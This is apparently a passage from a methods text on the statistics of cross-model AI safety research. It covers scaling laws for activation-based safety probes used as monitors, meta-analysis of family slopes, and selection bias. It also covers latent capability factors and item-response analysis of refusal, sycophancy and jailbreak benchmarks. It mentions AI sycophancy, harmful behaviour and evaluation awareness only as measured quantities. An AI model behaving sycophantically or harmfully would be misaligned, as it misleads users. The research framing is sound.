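A meta-analysis can also combine the slopes of model families. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports five such slopes. A safety probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to flag, for example, a harmful request or a false statement. Developers use probes as monitors that need little compute, but each new model requires a new probe, and nobody knows in advance how well it will work.

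Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families. They wrote six datasets of paired examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the truth dataset, for instance, one statement names the military branch a man served in and its partner names a different branch. They measured probe error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 0 for a perfect probe.

With a million labelled examples, the error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. The error E closely followed a power law, E = A × N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^(−α). The results below are for a probe that reads every layer and every token.

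| Family | Models | Largest size divided by smallest | α | Error after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 | × 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 | × 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 | × 0.89 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 | × 0.93 |

The paper gives each slope a 90% interval that covers only the random variation from retraining the probe. For Qwen 2.5, this interval runs from 0.205 to 0.225, but the scatter of the seven models around their line implies a much wider one, from about 0.18 to 0.26.

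### The average family and the next family

Wu and Wei do not combine the slopes, but their table lets us do so. If we treat the five slopes as exact, their average is 0.247 and their standard deviation is 0.122. The standard error of the average is 0.122/√5, or 0.055. With the cutoff of 2.78 for four degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for α runs from 0.095 to 0.398. At the average slope, each doubling multiplies the error by 0.84, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.94. The normal cutoff of 1.96 would have given an interval from 0.78 to 0.91.

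A prediction for a sixth family also has to include the spread among families. The standard deviation becomes 0.122 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.134, and the prediction interval for α runs from −0.124 to 0.618, so the factor for the new family is between 0.65 and 1.09. Some statisticians use three degrees of freedom, which widens the range to between 0.63 and 1.13. Both ranges include 1, which would mean no improvement with size.

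The two results are consistent. The confidence interval describes the average over all families of this kind, and it excludes 1, so probes get better with size on average. The prediction interval describes a single untested family, which could lie well above or below that average. With the same average and spread, adding more families would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width but barely change the prediction interval, as the next table shows.

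| Families tested | Interval for the average factor | Interval for a new family's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.65 to 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.70 to 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.82 to 0.86 | 0.71 to 1.00 |

The calculated chance of no improvement in a sixth family is about 7%, but this depends heavily on assuming that slopes are normally distributed. If they are log-normal instead, and so always positive, the prediction interval runs from 0.45 to 0.97. Five families are too few to tell which assumption is right. In Wu and Wei's data, error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, but these come from only five families, and five successes out of five are compatible with error falling in as few as 48% of all families.

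Treating the slopes as exact also exaggerates the differences between families. Wu and Wei fitted a line to each pair of neighbouring Qwen 2.5 sizes and got slopes from −0.08 to 0.57, so a family with two or three sizes can have an unusual slope by chance. If the models in every family scatter around their line by about 10%, as the Qwen 2.5 models do, the slopes for OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 have standard errors of about 0.1, and the estimate of τ falls from 0.12 to about 0.09. The random-effects formula then gives an average factor of 0.83, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.92. The prediction interval narrows to 0.68–1.03, which still just includes a factor of 1, or no improvement.

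A simpler probe, which reads only the last token at one layer, gives similar results. Its five factors range from 0.72 to 0.96. Their average is 0.81, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.93, and the prediction interval is 0.57 to 1.15.

Researchers studying a new model family can avoid much of this uncertainty by first training probes on its smaller models. When Wu and Wei fitted their law to at least three sizes of one family, it predicted the next size's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. In Qwen 2.5, the slope became stable with about four sizes spread over a tenfold range, but few families have that many sizes.

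### Studies that share models

The standard random-effects formula assumes that the estimates are independent. When a study contributes several, a three-level model adds a term for the study:

y_ij = μ + ξ_j + ζ_ij + e_ij.

The term ξ_j is shared by all estimates from study j, and ζ_ij is the deviation of one estimate within that study. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) used this model to combine 195 accuracy figures from 20 studies of sentiment in tweets. About 71% of the variation was between studies. If every study had contributed the same number of figures, treating all 195 as independent would have made the standard error about 2.7 times too small.

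Separate cross-model studies also share models. Suppose ten studies each estimate the slope of sycophancy against model size in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, giving 30 slopes. Assume the slopes vary with a standard deviation of 5 points between families and 3 points between studies, with no other error. Treating the 30 slopes as independent gives a standard error of √((25 + 9)/30), or 1.1 points. The correct standard error is √(25/3 + 9/10), or 3.0 points, because there are only three families, and an eleventh study of the same families would barely reduce it.

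Qwen 1.5 models appear in both the single-message and the conversational persuasion studies, so the second slope is not a fully independent replication of the first. Wu and Wei acknowledge that their predictions are not independent either. Their law came within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for repeating the error of the largest model already tested. They calculate the interval for this gap by resampling 36 combinations of probe, task and family. These combinations come from only three families, so the interval, from 8 to 39 points, is probably too narrow for a claim about other families.

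Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders. The average difference favoured the models by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. They treated the 12 estimates as independent, although five of the seven studies supplied two each. Nine estimates are for OpenAI models and three are for Anthropic models, which is a narrow basis for a conclusion about language models in general.

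Estimates can also differ widely even when their average is near zero. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, so about three quarters of the variation between estimates is not due to sampling error. With equal weights, the prediction interval for a new comparison runs from roughly −0.23 to 0.27, so a new study could find a clear advantage for either side.

To explain the differences, the researchers added the type of model, the format and the subject area to a meta-regression. None had a significant effect alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies. A regression with five coefficients and an intercept can easily explain that much variation among 12 estimates by chance. The design is also badly confounded. Every Claude estimate comes from a conversation and every GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 estimate from a single message. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations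 are all about politics and its single messages are all about health. The regression even ranks the GPT-3 models above GPT-4. The researchers warn that it may be overfitted.

### Missing results

A meta-analysis can combine only the results that researchers report. Suppose size has no effect on some behaviour, but journals publish only studies that find a significant increase. The published slopes would average 2.3 standard errors above zero. Ten of them would agree unusually well because they would all lie just above the significance threshold, so the estimate of τ² would be zero. The interval for the average slope would run from 1.7 to 3.0 standard errors, and the Hartung-Knapp correction would narrow it further if the analyst let q fall below 1.

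Egger's test checks for publication bias by testing whether less precise studies report larger effects. Hölbling and colleagues found this pattern (p = 0.018), but a second method estimated that no studies were missing, and they concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. With 12 estimates from seven studies, neither method is reliable enough to show whether the bias is present. Hölbling and colleagues also excluded four eligible papers because the necessary statistics were missing.

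A single study that measures many families avoids selection between studies if it reports every family it tested. Dropping Qwen from the evaluation-awareness trend would have biased a meta-analysis of family slopes just as it biased the original trend. Wu and Wei probed 59 models and based their main results on 20, but they list the other 39 and report them in an appendix. These include three base models from Nemotron-H and three from Qwen 1.5, which they tested only with the simpler probe. Including them would have raised the number of families in that comparison from five to seven.

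## Larger collections of models and purpose-trained ones

Better statistics can measure the uncertainty that comes from having few models, but only more models can reduce it. Researchers can collect scores for dozens or thousands of public models, or train their own set in which little besides size changes.

### A capability score from many benchmarks

Parameter counts are a poor way to compare models in a large public collection, because developers of closed models don't disclose them and training methods improve from year to year. Researchers therefore often replace size with a latent factor, a quantity inferred from how scores on many tests vary together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used one to examine whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on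 safety.

Ren and colleagues began with a matrix of scores for 26 chat models (rows) on 12 capability benchmarks (columns), such as school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find one weight per benchmark, with squares that add up to 1, so that the weighted sums vary as much as possible across models. These weights are the first principal component, and a model's weighted sum is its capability score. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. For each safety benchmark, they correlated the models' ranking on that benchmark with their ranking by capability score.

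The first component accounted for 71% of the variation in the capability scores. That sounds like evidence for a single underlying ability, but it mostly restates how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If b benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b

of the variation. The average correlation between these benchmarks was 0.675, which gives 70% for twelve of them.

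The next table lists some of the results for safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher is safer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
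| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. One of these is TruthfulQA. Its creators had reported that larger models did worse on it, but by 2024 its scores correlated positively with capability even among base models (0.70).

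A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures capability. The developers of the strongest models may also do the most safety training, which would produce the same pattern.

### Nine families beneath 26 models

Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, and the other 18 come from eight other families. The analysis treats all 26 as independent. In the published capability scores, about half of the variation in capability rank is within families and half is between them. Each correlation therefore mixes within-family and between-family relationships, as a pooled slope does.

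With 26 independent models, the 95% interval for the sycophancy correlation would run from about −0.84 to −0.38. If each family counted only once, it would run from −0.92 to −0.01. The interval stays below zero even under this harsh correction, but the strength of the correlation becomes very uncertain.

The low correlations are less secure. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.40 low, which is roughly the threshold for statistical significance with 26 independent models. The interval for human-written jailbreaks runs from about −0.62 to 0.08, so the data do not show that resistance to jailbreaks is unrelated to capability.

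A permutation test that shuffles scores only within families would be a simple improvement. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) used one to check whether a correlation across language models came only from differences between families. Small studies have too few ways to shuffle scores within families for this test, but the 26 models in *Safetywashing* allow about 139 million. Most of that number comes from Qwen, so the test would depend heavily on one family.

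### Correlations that vanish in larger panels

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how adding models can change a result. The paper compares four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Among the first seven models, those that did less of a harmful task were more likely to flag harmless records of agent activity as unsafe. The rank correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between safety and false alarms, but it was 0.02 with 18 models.

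The team then drew random sets of seven models from the 18, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Another correlation, between general knowledge and the ability to recognise harmless records, fell from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20 models.

Eighteen models were still too few to show that the trade-off is absent. The correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when each developer's models were left out in turn. Wang and colleagues also did not claim any latent factors, because a comparison with random data supported none.

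Wang and colleagues' strongest result, after adjustment for general knowledge, was a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between refusing harmful agent tasks and resisting jailbreaks. They resampled whole developers, which gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Treating the models as independent would have given about 0.4 to 0.9.

Studies with more models can still disagree because they define capability differently. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relation between a model's tendency towards dangerous behaviour and its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. *Safetywashing* had used ratings from the same site to measure alignment, and found a correlation of 0.62 between those ratings and capability.

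### Several kinds of safety in 192 models

Measuring a trend in "safety" also depends on whether safety is a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), co-led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examined this with eight benchmarks, 5,255 items and 192 models.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is from the same set of answers. The probability that a model gives the answer a benchmark rewards is

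P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. On an item with a = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. "Ability" here may simply be a habit of refusing.

Using the 134 models with complete scores, the researchers estimated a separate ability for each model on each of the eight benchmarks. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few latent factors that could produce the correlations between these abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

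The first factor was refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89), but they tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). The second factor was truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to refusal. The third, contextual harm, came from AdvBench and a health benchmark, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.58.

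The average correlation among all eight benchmarks was only 0.10. A researcher who plots their average score against model size could therefore see it rise or fall depending on how many refusal benchmarks it includes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) similarly found, across 56 benchmarks, that safety benchmarks with the same label did not rank models consistently, unlike capability benchmarks that shared a label.

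The 192 models come from 36 developers, with 72 of the models from Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI. At least five models listed under other developers have names that identify them as derivatives of Meta's Llama. Two entries appear to be the same model under different names. The analysis has no term for model family or developer.

That omission matters most for the third factor. With 134 independent models, the interval for the correlation of 0.58 would run from 0.46 to 0.68. If the models carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, it would run from 0.28 to 0.78. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their criteria gave different numbers of factors, and they consider only "at least two" secure.

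Related models also make a test on held-out models too easy. The team selected 25 items that reproduced the ranking on refusal strictness with a correlation of 0.94 in held-out models. But they split the models at random, so many of the held-out models had close relatives among those used to choose the items. Holding out whole families would show whether the short test works for a new developer's models.

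Counting independent lineages is difficult without reliable family trees. PhyloLM can estimate relatedness from outputs alone, but Tieman and Markou found that it ranked pairs among 30 models differently from their own similarity measure. The count would therefore depend on which measure a researcher chose.

### Scaling models with family terms

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built family into the method. They gave each model several latent skills, such as mathematics and instruction following, and modelled each skill as

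θ = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t),

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The term α is the family's own level, drawn from a normal distribution. An S-shaped curve, with a floor at the score expected from guessing, then turns the skills into benchmark scores.

Their formula for uncertainty depends on the number of families, which is the right unit for a claim about families in general. But they counted a base model and its chat version as two families. This gave 75 families for 168 models on one leaderboard and 146 for 216 models on another. If the two models in each pair shared all their peculiarities, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of up to 1.4.

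The model also gives every family the same slope, although slopes can differ widely, as they did for safety probes. Cai and colleagues tested their prediction intervals on six held-out models, and nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. Smaller versions of those six were in the data, so the test only covered predicting the next size of a known family, not a model from an unfamiliar one. Only one of the 12 benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is common in safety research.

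*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which accepted submissions from anyone. The paper warns of pseudoreplication, because many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If 4,000 entries came from 50 base models with an intraclass correlation of 0.6, they would give as much information about an average as 83 independent models.

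They measured how far the effect of size varied with the benchmark, the architecture, the contributor and the type of tuning. The slope's reliability was

β² / (β² + σ²) = 0.53,

where β is the average slope and σ² is the total variance of the slopes around it. The standard deviation of the slopes is therefore about 94% of the average slope. If the slopes are normally distributed, roughly one in seven combinations of benchmark, architecture, contributor and tuning would show scores falling with size.

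Hardy and colleagues report a much higher reliability, 0.97, for a latent general factor. But this second analysis groups models by contributor, so it treats two people's versions of the same Qwen model as unrelated. They caution that the two reliability figures are not directly comparable. Neither analysis included a safety benchmark.

| Study | Models | What lies beneath the count | Allowance for related models |
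|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 9 families | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 22 | 9 developers | Leaving out or resampling developers |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 36 developers, some using others' base models | None |
| Cai and colleagues | 168 and 216 | 75 and 146 families, counting chat versions separately | A level for each family, one shared slope |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | An unreported number of base models | Architecture and contributor, or contributor alone |

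### Models that developers chose to release

Even a complete collection of public models would be a biased sample of the models that developers train, because developers test models before release and retrain or shelve those that behave badly. Suppose the rate of harmful behaviour rises by 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, the rates of equally sized models have a standard deviation of 5 points, and developers release only models with rates below 20%.

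| Parameters (billions) | Average harmful rate, all trained models (%) | Share released (%) | Average harmful rate, released models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 98 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 15 | 84 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 16 | 17.4 |

With equal numbers of released models at each size, the slope among them is about 2.5 points instead of 5. Testing more released models would estimate the 2.5 more precisely but would not reveal the 5. The lower slope is the right one for choosing among released models, but it is dangerously low for a developer about to train a larger model.

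Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated traits. If capability and safety were unrelated, and developers released only the half of their models with the highest sum of the two, the correlation among released models would be −0.47, because a model weak on one trait would be released only if it were very strong on the other. The negative correlations in *Safetywashing* could partly reflect this kind of selection, though nobody outside the developers can check.

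Developers also withdraw old models from their online services, so later researchers cannot test them or repeat earlier studies. In the 192-model study, 23 models lacked results on at least one benchmark, including three of Anthropic's six. A model can also change while keeping the same name. After two months, one online model's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items were scored differently, when 2% would have been normal. On leaderboards, contributors decide what to submit, and Hardy and colleagues say that their 4,000 models do not represent language models in general.

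### Suites in which only size or seed varies

A controlled suite avoids this selection because its developer trains every model according to a plan and releases all of them. Baherwani and colleagues used a part of Pythia with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 training runs. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, so there are 7,700 models to download. These models come from only 50 independent runs of one recipe, and they count as a single observation for a claim about families in general.

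Within that recipe, researchers can use the suite to answer questions that they can't answer with public models. Because the data and training procedure stay the same, a difference between the averages at two sizes is due to size or to settings, such as the learning rate, that developers usually adjust with size.

Suppose results for models of the same size vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one seed at each of the five sizes, the 95% interval for a straight-line slope would extend about 14 points either side of the estimate. With ten seeds at each size, it would extend about 3 points. Most single-run studies cannot measure this standard deviation directly and have to estimate it from the scatter around a fitted line, which may not match the true trend.

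Repeated seeds also let researchers test the shape of a trend. With ten seeds at each of five model sizes, the spread among seeds gives 5 × 9 = 45 degrees of freedom for estimating chance variation. Fitting a straight line to the five averages leaves three degrees of freedom. If the averages depart from the line by more than the variation among seeds can explain (an F above about 2.8), the researcher can reject the line without choosing a breakpoint. A suite can therefore distinguish a gradual change in the success rate from a jump in a single run.

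Such a study can still be narrow in other ways. Baherwani and colleagues defined each of their main tasks by a single prompt, but they checked that similar findings held with several prompts.

The greatest drawback of purpose-trained models is how much they differ from the systems that safety claims are about. Models in the 192-model study range from 1 billion to roughly a trillion parameters, while the largest Pythia model with ten seeds has fewer than half a billion. These Pythia models also have no post-training, so testing whether they refuse harmful requests would mean little.

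Extending the design to larger models would take far more compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size. A single 70-billion-parameter run would then need about 29,000 times as much compute as one at 410 million, and a comparable suite would need ten runs at every size. Researchers would also have to decide whether to repeat post-training with several seeds.

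### Matching the models to the claim

| Claim | Many public models | A controlled suite |
|---|---|---|
| Among released models, the more capable ones are more sycophantic | Can support it, with allowance for families | Cannot test it |
| Two safety benchmarks rank current models differently | Can support it | Cannot test it |
| More parameters in the same recipe change a behaviour | Weak support, from comparisons within families | Can support it for that recipe and range of sizes |
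| A jump with size is more than the luck of one training run | Cannot test it with one run per model | Can support it within the tested range |
| The next frontier model will behave in a certain way | Tentative support, if it resembles earlier models | Little support without larger models and post-training |

Researchers can combine parts of both designs by giving public base models identical post-training, as the persuasion studies did. This costs far less than pretraining and works with models of up to hundreds of billions of parameters. But the base models still differ in their data, and the researchers' post-training replaces the developer's. That helps in a study of persuasion, where differences in developers' post-training are a nuisance, but in a study of refusal or sycophancy it removes much of what the developer did to make the model safe, so researchers may learn little about the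 version people use.
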